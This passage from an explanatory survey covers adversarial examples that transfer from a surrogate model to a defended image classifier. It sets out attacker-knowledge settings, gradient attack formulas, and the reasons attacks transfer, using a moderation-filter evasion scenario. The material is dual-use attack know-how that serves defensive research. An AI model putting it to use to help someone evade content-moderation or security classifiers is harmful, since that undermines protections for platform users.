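# Defending classifiers against adversarial examples made on a different model

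## What the attacker knows: white-box, classifier mismatch and architecture mismatch

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, for example handwritten digits into 0 to 9, or e-mails into spam and legitimate mail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier puts it in the wrong category. The change is usually very small, and the input looks much the same to a person. Researchers have studied ways of deceiving classifiers since the early 2000s. The subject grew quickly after 2014, when Szegedy and colleagues reported that changes too small to see can make deep neural networks misclassify images.

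The standard methods for making an adversarial example require access to a model's inner workings, which the owner of a deployed classifier seldom publishes. Keeping them secret gives only limited protection. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one altered image often fools many networks, even when they differ in architecture (the arrangement of their layers) or training data. An attacker can therefore build or download a substitute, called the surrogate model, use it to work out the alteration, and submit the altered image to the target model. If the image fools the target too, this is called transfer.

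How well a defence stops transferred attacks depends on what the attacker knows. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three settings, which are white-box, classifier mismatch and architecture mismatch. To illustrate them, suppose a company screens its users' pictures with a publicly released image classifier, and has added an unannounced step that removes noise from each picture before it is classified. People do try to evade such screening, and *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (Alecci, Conti and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which social network users evaded pornography detectors with ordinary image filters.

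### Computing an attack

Here x is the input, a list of numbers such as the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 greyscale image, y is its correct class, and f is the classifier. The attacker looks for an altered input x̃ close to x. In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, so that f(x̃) ≠ y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a class t in advance and wants f(x̃) = t. For a filter that only blocks or admits a picture, the two aims are the same.

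Most of the literature measures how close an adversarial example is to the original input by the l2 or l-infinity norm of the change. The l2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives an l-infinity norm of 0.1 and an l2 norm of 2.8. Turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) conceded in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

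Training a network means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss J(x, y, θ), a number that is high when the network's answer is far from the correct class. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise the loss. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The fast gradient attack, a variant that Bhagoji and colleagues wrote for the l2 norm, takes one step of length ε in that direction:

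x̃ = x + ε · ∇ₓJ(x, y, θ) / ‖∇ₓJ(x, y, θ)‖₂

The older fast gradient sign attack, from Goodfellow and colleagues, works in the l-infinity norm. It keeps only the sign of each entry of the gradient and moves every pixel up or down by the full ε:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y, θ))

The attack is strong because images have many pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, this step shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with n while the l-infinity norm of the change stays at ε, so pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output.

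Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y, θ)) ]

The projection Π brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. In the l-infinity norm, it clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) started PGD from a random point inside the budget and argued that it is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients.

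The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the classifier choose a wrong class. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant times a penalty, which falls as the wrong class's raw score rises relative to the right class's. A confidence parameter, κ, sets the margin by which the wrong class must lead. Carlini and Wagner used high-margin examples made on an undefended network to attack a defended one.

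All of these attacks use θ. An attacker without the target's weights runs the same computation on a surrogate and submits the result to the target. The transfer success rate is the share of inputs classified correctly by the target before the attack that it misclassifies afterwards. Bhagoji and colleagues used this measure to exclude mistakes the classifier makes without an attack.

### The three settings

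In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the classification function, all its parameters and whether a defence is in use. For the picture filter, this attacker is an employee who leaves with the weights and the cleaning step's code. Bhagoji and colleagues call the assumption conservative, since few real attackers know this much. They add that a system that withstands this attacker does not depend on secrecy for its security.

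In classifier mismatch, the attacker knows the training data, the original classifier's architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the strength of regularisation) that the owner used to train it before adding the defence. The attacker uses these to train a copy, which Bhagoji and colleagues assume matches the undefended classifier perfectly. The attacker does not know that a defence exists, so the mismatch is between the copy and the defended model. In the example, an outsider finds out which public model the company uses, downloads it, crafts a picture that fools it and uploads the picture, not knowing that a cleaning step comes first.

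In architecture mismatch, the attacker is again unaware of the defence and does not know the architecture either, so they train some other model on whatever part of the training data is available. Here the outsider knows only that the company blocks certain kinds of picture, and trains or downloads any classifier that does a similar job. Bhagoji and colleagues give the example of a five-layer network used as the surrogate for a three-layer target.

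Their defence chooses a linear transformation B using the training data, trains a classifier f′ on the transformed data, and deploys the combination f(x) = f′(Bx). The white-box attacker computes the gradient of the whole combination, including B. In classifier mismatch, the attacker follows the same training procedure on untransformed data, and so computes the gradient of a different function. In architecture mismatch, the attacker's training procedure differs as well. The defence reduced attackers' success in all three settings.

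The perfect copy is a strong assumption, and how realistic it is depends on the model. Bhagoji and colleagues tested classifier mismatch on a linear support vector machine, a simple classifier with a single best set of weights, so anyone who trains it with the same data and settings gets the same result. A neural network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and training runs that start from different random weights end with different ones. For a neural network, the assumption holds mainly when the owner has deployed a published model unchanged, as the imaginary company did.

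Other researchers called architecture mismatch "black-box". Bhagoji and colleagues avoided that term, explaining in a footnote that they wanted theirs to show exactly what the attacker lacks. Later papers support their choice, because they use "black-box" in different ways. In *Divided We Fall* (2025), a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model or any defence but can send inputs and read the outputs. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies "transfer-based black-box attacks", in which the attacker doesn't query the target while crafting the examples. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) uses the term only for attackers who can query, and treats transfer attacks as a separate class. So if a paper says a defence resists black-box attacks without defining the term, readers can't tell whether the attacker could test inputs on the target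 beforehand.

### Four attackers often confused with these

**Same architecture, different random weights.** Suppose the company had trained its own classifier from a published recipe. An outsider could follow the recipe and get a network with the same architecture but different weights. This attacker may or may not also know the defence, which can matter more than knowing the weights. Mądry and colleagues protected a network by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. They attacked it with seven-step PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using a budget of 8 on a colour scale of 0 to 255. Without an attack, the network classified 87.3% of the images correctly. Attacks computed on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%, and attacks from an independently trained copy that had undergone the same adversarial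 training reduced it to 64.2%. Attacks from a copy trained only on ordinary images reduced it only to 86.0%. Mądry and colleagues described the attacks from both copies as black-box, although only the ordinary copy resembles classifier mismatch. These results come from one network on one dataset.

An attacker who knows about a defence can build a similar one into the surrogate. For example, an outsider might hear a company engineer mention the cleaning step at a conference, train a similar cleaner and attach it to the surrogate before computing the attack. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this attacker a "limited-knowledge adversary", though they studied detectors, which are add-on models that try to flag adversarial inputs. The limited-knowledge adversary knows the detection scheme and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector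 nor the exact training data, and so trains a substitute on separate data of similar size and quality. Where the classifier and detector are separate models, Carlini and Wagner give this attacker the real classifier and withhold only the detector, to measure what the detector adds. Their "zero-knowledge adversary", who attacks the unprotected model without knowing that a detector exists, is nearly the same as the attacker in classifier mismatch.

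**A surrogate trained on the target's outputs.** The attacker needs little data and no knowledge of the architecture, but must be able to submit inputs to the target. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) began with a handful of inputs, such as ten images of each digit, and trained a first surrogate on the labels the target returned. They then shifted each input slightly in the direction that most changed the surrogate's output, used the target to label the new inputs, and trained again. After several rounds, the surrogate's boundaries between classes approximated the target's. Against the picture filter, a user could upload many pictures, note which get through, and train a model on the results. Because the labels come from the defended system, the surrogate imitates the filter and the cleaning step together, even if the user doesn't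 know the cleaning step exists. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a review of methods for copying models through their outputs, classifies these attackers by what they know of the training data, whether they see labels, confidence scores or more, and whether they know the architecture.

In a **query attack**, a user repeatedly uploads altered versions of one forbidden picture, keeping the changes that bring it closer to acceptance. The attacker doesn't need a surrogate. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives two well-known examples: ZOO, which estimates the target's gradient by making small changes to the input and comparing the outputs, and Square Attack, which aims to use fewer queries. Some attackers combine methods, for instance by starting the queries from an example made on a surrogate.

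| Attacker | Training data | Architecture | Defence | Target's weights | May query the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No need |
| Classifier mismatch | Yes | Yes | No | Only those of the undefended version, through a perfect copy | No |
| Architecture mismatch | All or part | No | No | No | No |
| Same architecture, different random weights | Yes | Yes | Varies from test to test | No | No |
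| Defence-aware surrogate | Same or similar data | Usually | Yes, but not its trained parameters | No, or only the classifier's | No |
| Surrogate trained on the target's answers | A few inputs at most | No | No | No | Yes, to label training inputs |
| Query attack | No | No | No | No | Yes, to steer the attack |

Access to the target, through its weights or through queries, also changes the order in which the defender and attacker move. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* models white-box and query attacks as games in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds. In a transfer attack, both move at the same time because the attacker cannot see the defender's choice. If the outsider learns of the company's cleaning step, they gain part of the white-box attacker's advantage without obtaining any weights.

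### Later schemes for describing attacker knowledge

Alecci and colleagues set out to test the classifiers of large technology companies through their public interfaces, but did not know how to train a surrogate because they had no idea what data the companies had used, in what proportions, or with which architecture. Their DUMB model turns these uncertainties into three conditions, which give it its name: dataset source, model architecture and balance. Balance is the proportion of training examples in each class, which matters for tasks such as spotting botnets, where harmless traffic far outnumbers harmful traffic. The attacker and owner can agree or differ on each condition, which gives eight cases.

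| Case | Dataset source | Architecture | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Same | Same | Same |
| C2 | Same | Same | Different |
| C3 | Same | Different | Same |
| C4 | Same | Different | Different |
| C5 | Different | Same | Same |
| C6 | Different | Same | Different |
| C7 | Different | Different | Same |
| C8 | Different | Different | Different |

Alecci and colleagues found that attacks lost much of their strength when there were mismatches. In their experiments, one set of cat and dog pictures came from Bing and the other from Google, but the task was the same. They also point out that a real attacker without white-box access does not know which case applies.

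The DUMB model treats C1 as the white-box setting for simplicity, although two networks with the same data, architecture and balance can still have different weights. Architecture mismatch fits C3 or C4 when the attacker has the owner's data, and C7 or C8 otherwise. The model has no condition for the defence, so classifier mismatch has no case of its own and is C1 with a hidden defence. Researchers who use the scheme to test defences have to add the defence themselves. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) does this to examine adversarial training for detectors of synthetic media. It keeps the classes balanced throughout, so it needs only C1, C3, C5 and C7.

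In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security), Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) divide the attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. Knowledge of the defence has three levels, in which the attacker knows the method and its parameters, the method alone, or only a list of methods that the owner might have used. They represent each piece of knowledge as an oracle that the attacker can consult. One oracle dominates another if the attacker can feasibly compute the second's output from the first's. For example, confidence scores dominate labels because the label is the class with the highest score. Exact knowledge of the architecture dominates a list of candidates that includes it.

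The resulting order is only partial. A white-box attacker knows everything that an attacker under classifier mismatch knows, and that attacker knows everything that one under architecture mismatch knows. An attacker who can query the target cannot be ranked against either kind of mismatch, because querying for labels does not reveal the architecture and knowing the architecture does not provide the target's answers. A single scale from white through grey to black therefore cannot represent the order. The framework does separate the two copies in the experiment by Mądry and colleagues, because it includes knowledge of the defence, which the attacker has in full in one case and lacks in the other.

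Fenaux and Kerschbaum also describe the attack as a game. The owner trains a model, and the attacker consults the permitted oracles and submits an input. The attacker wins if the input passes any check the owner runs for suspicious inputs and the classifier misclassifies it. To account for errors the classifier makes without an attack, their score subtracts the squared error rate on unaltered inputs from the squared success rate of the attack. For example, an attack that succeeds half the time against a classifier that errs on a quarter of unaltered inputs scores 0.5² − 0.25², or about 0.19. The transfer success rate accounts for these errors by excluding inputs that the target misclassified before they were altered.

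Fenaux and Kerschbaum applied the scheme to 83 papers on attacks, most from 2022 or later, and found that none used any information about a defence. Most of the transfer attacks in their detailed comparison were cases of architecture mismatch, where the attacker has the training data but can only guess at the architecture. The best of these performed nearly as well as white-box attacks, but every transfer result in the comparison was for an undefended model, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum could not tell whether the same holds for defended ones.

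The usual assumptions may favor the attacker most when it comes to data. Suya, Suri and colleagues, in another *SoK* (2024), sorted 164 attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much the target's answers reveal, how much data the attacker starts with, and how closely that data resembles the target's. They treat downloaded models separately, because a model trained on data like the target's gives the attacker some of the benefit of having that data. They found almost no work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, which they consider perhaps the most realistic case. Newer studies still tend to assume that the attacker's resources closely match the target's. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026), the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or parameters and can't query it,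 but does know which traffic features it uses and trains a surrogate built from decision trees on public or closely matched data. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also rules out any access to the target, but in some of its tests the surrogate and target share every component except the one under study. When that component is the purifier that cleans the input, the attacker is in much the same position as an outsider who knows the target's classifier and has built a different purifier.

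## Why an attack loses strength on a different model

An attacker who works with a surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, which usually raises the target's loss more slowly than the target's own gradient would. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) worked out how much more slowly.

Write g for the gradient of the target's loss at an input x, and ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss at the same input. A small change δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g. The attacker takes a step of length ε along the surrogate's gradient, so δ = ε · ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂, and the target's loss rises by

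ΔJ ≈ ε · (ĝ · g) / ‖ĝ‖₂ = ε · ‖g‖₂ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine of this angle is the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

A white-box attacker follows g and raises the loss by ε · ‖g‖₂. An attacker with a surrogate raises it by only cos φ times as much, and so needs a budget 1/cos φ times as large for the same effect. The required budget doubles when cos φ is 0.5 and grows tenfold when it is 0.1. When cos φ is 0 or negative, no budget is large enough, at least while the approximation holds.

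The same reasoning works for the l-infinity norm, with a different measure of agreement. The attacker uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient, so changing a pixel raises the target's loss if the sign matches that of the target's gradient and lowers it otherwise. If the signs match on pixels that account for three quarters of the target's gradient, measured by the sum of absolute values, the attack has 0.75 − 0.25, or half, of the white-box effect.

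### A worked example

In a simple example, the target and the surrogate each multiply two input numbers by two weights and add the results. A positive score means the correct class, and a negative score means the wrong one. The target has weights (3, 4), the surrogate has weights (5, 0), and the input is (0.2, 0.1). Both models give it a score of 1. Both weight vectors have length 5, so a step directly against a model's own weights lowers that model's score by five times the length of the step. A white-box attack on the target therefore needs a step of 0.2 to reach the boundary between the classes.

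The smallest step that brings the surrogate to its boundary is also 0.2. The surrogate's score doesn't depend on the second number, so the attacker lowers only the first. This reduces the target's score by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, to 0.4, so the target still classifies the input correctly. The alignment is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6, and the formula gives a required step of 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. Lowering the first number by that much does bring the target's score to 0.

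| Length of step | Direction | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | Against the target's weights | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.2 | Against the surrogate's weights | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1/3 | Against the surrogate's weights | −0.67 | 0 |

An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate makes a mistake will fail here, but would succeed by continuing in the same direction. Since the attacker cannot see the target's boundary, it makes sense to use the whole perturbation budget. Demontis and colleagues call this a maximum-confidence attack, as opposed to a minimum-distance attack. Carlini and Wagner's confidence parameter κ also pushes an example past the surrogate's boundary.

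*FlyHack* (2026) shows that an attack can transfer much more often when its perturbation is larger than needed to fool the original model. The paper compares 50 networks modelled on the wiring of the fly's visual system with six convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Perturbations just large enough to fool one fly network fooled another 15% of the time, and this rose to 61% under a fixed, larger size limit. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the rate rose from 29% to 50%.

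The distance between two models' boundaries determines how far the attacker must overshoot the first to cross the second. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues measured this distance for neural networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They reached the surrogate's boundary after moving an average l2 distance of 1.64 in the surrogate's adversarial direction. From that point, the target's boundary was on average 0.32 away if the target was undefended and 0.63 away if it had undergone adversarial training. Both gaps were small compared with their perturbation budget of 5. They used an early form of adversarial training, and the stronger version from Mądry and colleagues held up far better against attacks made on a copy trained without it.

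### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Besides the budget, the formula contains the size of the target's gradient and the alignment. Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which they define as the variance of the loss at a given point when the surrogate is retrained on new samples of the same kind of data. A very irregular loss has peaks that depend on the particular training sample. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may have little effect on the target, whose loss peaks elsewhere.

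They tested these ideas on classifiers that tell 8s from 9s, using separate sets of 5,900 digits for the surrogate and the target. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each type of classifier. Regularisation discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, and usually makes its loss smoother. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Strongly regularised surrogates had less variable losses, and on average their attacks transferred better. Surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

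The target's error under a transferred attack was also closer to its error under a white-box attack when alignment was higher, as the formula predicts. The results were similar for a detector of Android malware, where the attacker could add up to 30 features to each malicious app. However, these models were small, and the neural networks among them had only two hidden layers. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that alignment almost perfectly predicted transfer between different arrangements of its own defence. Some defences that combine several models therefore penalise alignment during training.

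### Why the gradients agree at all

If two models' gradients were unrelated, they would have almost no alignment. In n dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/n, a result that *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) uses in its analysis. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, the typical size of the cosine is 1/√784, or 1/28. An attacker would then need about 28 times the white-box perturbation budget, and half the time the cosine would be negative and the step would help the target model. The paper's bound also implies that a cosine beyond 0.2 in either direction would occur at most about once in three million draws. Attacks transfer much too often for the gradients to be unrelated, so something must align the gradients of independently trained models.

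An attack can transfer even when its direction is only loosely aligned with the target model's gradient. If a white-box attack on the target needs only a tenth of the budget, a cosine of 0.1 between the two is enough. Many different directions can meet this condition, because up to 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of α with the same gradient, or 100 directions for α = 0.1, provided the input has that many dimensions.

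Tramèr and colleagues used this result to estimate how many perpendicular directions fool a network. With a budget of 5 on MNIST, they found about 44 per digit on a fully connected surrogate, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. About 25 of these also fooled a deeper target. Random combinations of the directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89%. They argue that the larger these adversarial subspaces are, the more likely two models' subspaces are to overlap. For a pair of convolutional networks, they found 15 directions on the surrogate and only two that transferred, though random combinations still fooled the target 63% of the time. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) uses shared directions in query attacks. Its attack learns a small set of promising directions from a public model with a different architecture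 and training data, and searches only among those.

The data is probably one reason different models' adversarial subspaces overlap. Tramèr and colleagues attacked classifiers of 3s and 7s without a surrogate model, by shifting each digit along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

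*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a general explanation of why an attack made on one model can work on another. The paper defines a feature as any numerical function of the input. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct class, and robust if it still does so under the worst change the attacker is allowed to make. Some useful features are fragile, meaning that a small change can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training selects features only for usefulness, so networks learn fragile features along with robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same fragile features, so a perturbation that reverses one of them affects both networks.

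"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment that altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. In one version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so their visible content was consistently misleading. A new network trained only on these images still classified 43.7% of unaltered test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It must have learned from the small alterations, so these contained real information about the classes.

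They then trained five architectures on a set of this kind made with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. This is good evidence that shared fragile features contribute to transfer, though it is a correlation across only five architectures. The explanation also doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who built perturbations that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify from them.

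If shared features cause transfer, the way the surrogate was trained should matter. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that robust features are more universal than fragile ones, and found that attacks made on robust models transferred better, although the advantage shrank when the models were made even more robust. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found that the effect of using a highly robust surrogate depends on the target. Such a surrogate did better than an ordinary one against robust targets, but 35 percentage points worse on average against an ordinary network, probably because it no longer relies on the fragile features that make an ordinary network easiest to fool.

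*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) offers a more detailed mechanism. Networks often represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which is called superposition. The features' directions then cannot all be perpendicular, so activating one feature partly activates others. An attack can exploit this interference by making many small changes that together favour the wrong class. In small linear networks, the perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of at least 0.92 with those the theory predicts.

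Stevinson and colleagues then varied the correlations in the training data. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred.

They found that separately trained image classifiers developed similar patterns of interference, but they did not repeat the transfer experiment on these classifiers. The link between interference and the attack also weakened as the layer before the output widened. On CIFAR-10, the correlation fell from 0.89 with two dimensions to 0.16 with ten. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), which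 tested toy models and an 18-layer ResNet, likewise calls superposition at least one cause.

Two models can share adversarial examples even if they work differently inside. Gupta and colleagues considered two networks that compute the same function, but with one's internal representation a rotated version of the other's. Any change to the input harms both equally. A change made directly to one network's internal values harms the other only in proportion to a cosine, which is usually close to zero for a random rotation. They also trained ten ResNets that differed only in their random seeds. Perturbations of the images worked nearly as well on new networks as on the ones used to make them, while perturbations of the internal values mostly failed on the new networks.

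*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves an upper bound on how much strength an attack loses between a group of surrogate models and a group of target models. The bound depends on how differently the two groups respond to adversarial inputs, so an attacker without access to the targets cannot calculate it.

An attack made on one model can fail on another even when both are vulnerable. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic classifier on images of the digits 3 and 7, and more than 60% of attacks transferred between them. They then altered two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had the same sign in a 7 and opposite signs in a 3. A quadratic model can separate the digits perfectly using this clue, which a linear model cannot use. Small changes could still fool each model, but neither model's adversarial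 examples worked on the other. The clue was artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has a similar property.

Most of these theories have had little testing against defended models. Djilani and colleagues list ten explanations of transfer and the experiments behind them, and in half of the cases the target had no defence.

### What a different architecture changes

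Convolutional networks build up features from small neighbourhoods of an image. Vision transformers divide the image into patches and use attention, which lets every patch draw on information from every other patch, even in the early layers. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) found clear differences between their internal features and attributed them partly to this early use of global information.

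Convolutional networks and transformers also respond to different parts of a perturbation. Any image can be split into low, middle and high frequencies, which correspond to broad shading, medium-sized patterns and fine detail. According to *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), attacks on convolutional networks work mainly through middle and high frequencies, and attacks on transformers through low and middle ones. This would reduce alignment, because the frequency components of an image are perpendicular to one another. Any part of the perturbation in frequencies that don't affect the target uses up budget without raising the target's loss. If only a quarter of the squared length of the surrogate's gradient lies in frequencies that affect the target, the alignment cannot exceed 0.5. In a benchmark from *Devling into Adversarial Transferability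 on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a basic iterated attack made on ResNet-50 fooled another convolutional network 36.5% of the time but a vision transformer only 7.5%.

The effect of depth is harder to isolate. Djilani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that examples made on simpler or shallower models tend to transfer better to complex ones, which fits the finding that smoother surrogates work best. But Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing complexity across different learning algorithms, so their results don't show whether a shallow convolutional network would be a better surrogate than a deep transformer.

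Input resolution matters because many classifiers first shrink a picture to a fixed size. Suppose the picture filter from the previous section averages each block of two by two pixels into one. A perturbation that brightens two pixels in a block and darkens the other two by the same amount then disappears. A surrogate that works at full size may produce many such patterns, which don't affect the filter. Higher resolution also makes unrelated gradients less likely to align by chance. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so two unrelated gradients would have a typical cosine of about 1/388. Wang and colleagues resized all their images to 224 by 224, so their benchmark does not measure the effect of resolution.

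How models are trained can affect transfer more than whether they share an architecture. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that attacks transferred poorly between a robust and a non-robust model with the same architecture, but better between robust models with different architectures.

### Why targeted attacks transfer less

A targeted attack succeeds only if the target model scores the attacker's chosen class above every other class, not just the correct one. Suppose an attacker wants a picture of a truck to pass as a car, and the target model gives it scores of 5 for truck, 2 for ship and 1 for car. An adversarial example made on a surrogate model changes these scores to 2, 4 and 3. The target model now classifies the picture as a ship, so the targeted attack fails, though it would have succeeded as an untargeted one.

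Because features interfere with one another, a perturbation aimed at one class is likely to affect the scores of others. In one of Stevinson and colleagues' examples, a perturbation that changed the classification from truck to car also pushed the image towards ship and away from horse. The size of these side effects depends on how a network arranges its features, so another model may assign the image to a class the attacker didn't intend.

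The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that Liu and colleagues found early on that untargeted examples transfer much better than targeted ones on large image datasets. Targeted attacks also take more work, and Wang and colleagues' benchmark allows them 300 steps, compared with 10 for untargeted attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that most targeted attacks had almost no success on other models at a budget of 4/255. It also warns that untargeted attacks at 16/255, a common choice, can succeed just by damaging the image, so a high success rate doesn't prove that two models share adversarial directions. Targeted attacks can still transfer between very similar models. Gupta and colleagues' image perturbations, which were aimed at a specific class, worked across their ten ResNets.

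### Where the first-order account fails

The formula approximates the loss as linear, which is accurate only for small steps or smooth models. Over a longer distance the gradient changes, and an attack that keeps recalculating it can overfit to the surrogate. In Wang and colleagues' results, a single-step attack on ResNet-50 fooled that network 49.2% of the time and a vision transformer 11.9%. Taking ten smaller steps raised the ResNet-50 rate to 99.6% but lowered the transformer rate to 7.5%. Momentum, which carries over part of each earlier step, raised the transformer rate to 14.5%, and correcting each gradient with the average over nearby points raised it to 31.9%. Both techniques smooth out irregularities in the surrogate's loss.

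The formula also implies that a transferred attack can never beat a white-box attack with the same budget. Demontis and colleagues found exceptions in experiments on poisoning, where the attacker tampers with the training data, and they note that other researchers have seen the same with adversarial examples. A white-box attack can get stuck on a small bump in the target's loss that an attack computed on a smoother surrogate would get past.

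Alignment alone can predict transfer poorly. In *FlyHack*, convolutional networks of the same size had an average alignment of −0.08, yet half of the fixed-budget attacks between them succeeded. The formula would predict failure on average. These figures come from very few pairs, since there were only two networks of each size, and many inputs may have positive alignment even when the average is negative. Transfer can also depend on direction. In the same experiments, attacks made on the fly networks fooled the convolutional ones 45% of the time, but attacks in the other direction succeeded 25% of the time. The cosine between two gradients is the same in both directions, so the difference must come from something else, such as the size of the target's gradient or its distance from the boundary.

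Some targets, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. A random forest classifies an input by running it through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests. Demontis and colleagues fooled random forests with attacks made on other kinds of model. One tree tested whether a pixel was brighter than 0.002, and the attack raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, where the attacker could change only a few features, the forests were much harder to fool.

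A defence can also make a network's gradients less useful for attacks while barely moving its decision boundaries, which is known as gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues use it to explain why early adversarial training stopped white-box attacks better than transferred ones. The gradients of such a target may have almost no alignment with the surrogate's, which makes the target look protected against transfer. But a perturbation computed on an undefended surrogate, whose gradients are intact, can still move the input across the target's boundary.

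## How often mismatched attacks succeed in practice

Published transfer success rates range from under 1% to over 90%, depending on the attack, the surrogate, the perturbation budget and what the researchers counted as a success.

Papernot and colleagues reported some of the first high success rates in 2016, when they attacked digit classifiers hosted by three companies using surrogates trained on the labels each target returned. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84% of the adversarial examples, Amazon's 96% and Google's 89%. A second paper from that year, by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, showed that examples also transfer between very different kinds of model, such as neural networks, support vector machines and decision trees, though much more easily between some pairs than others. The commercial tests were easier for the attacker than either kind of mismatch, because the attacker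 could query the target (about 800 times for Amazon and Google) and the images were only handwritten digits.

In 2017, Liu and colleagues tested attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Targeted examples computed on a single network almost never made another network give the chosen label. They succeeded much more often when computed on several networks at once, by averaging the networks' class probabilities. Some of the examples computed this way also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service.

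### Attacks designed to transfer

Most later work tries to stop an attack from fitting its surrogate model too closely. Wang and colleagues sorted more than a hundred such methods into six groups and reran them under the same conditions. They used 1,000 photographs, a perturbation budget of 16/255 and, in most cases, ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

The best-known method is momentum. The attack keeps a running total g of the gradients from all its steps, scaled to equal size, and moves the image according to the sign of the total:

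gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y, θ) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y, θ)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ]

The factor μ sets how much of the earlier total is kept at each step. A direction that appears in only one step has little effect on the total, while one that recurs builds up. Related attacks average the gradient over many points near the current image, or look for a flat maximum, where the loss stays high all around, so that the example is less likely to sit on a peak specific to the surrogate.

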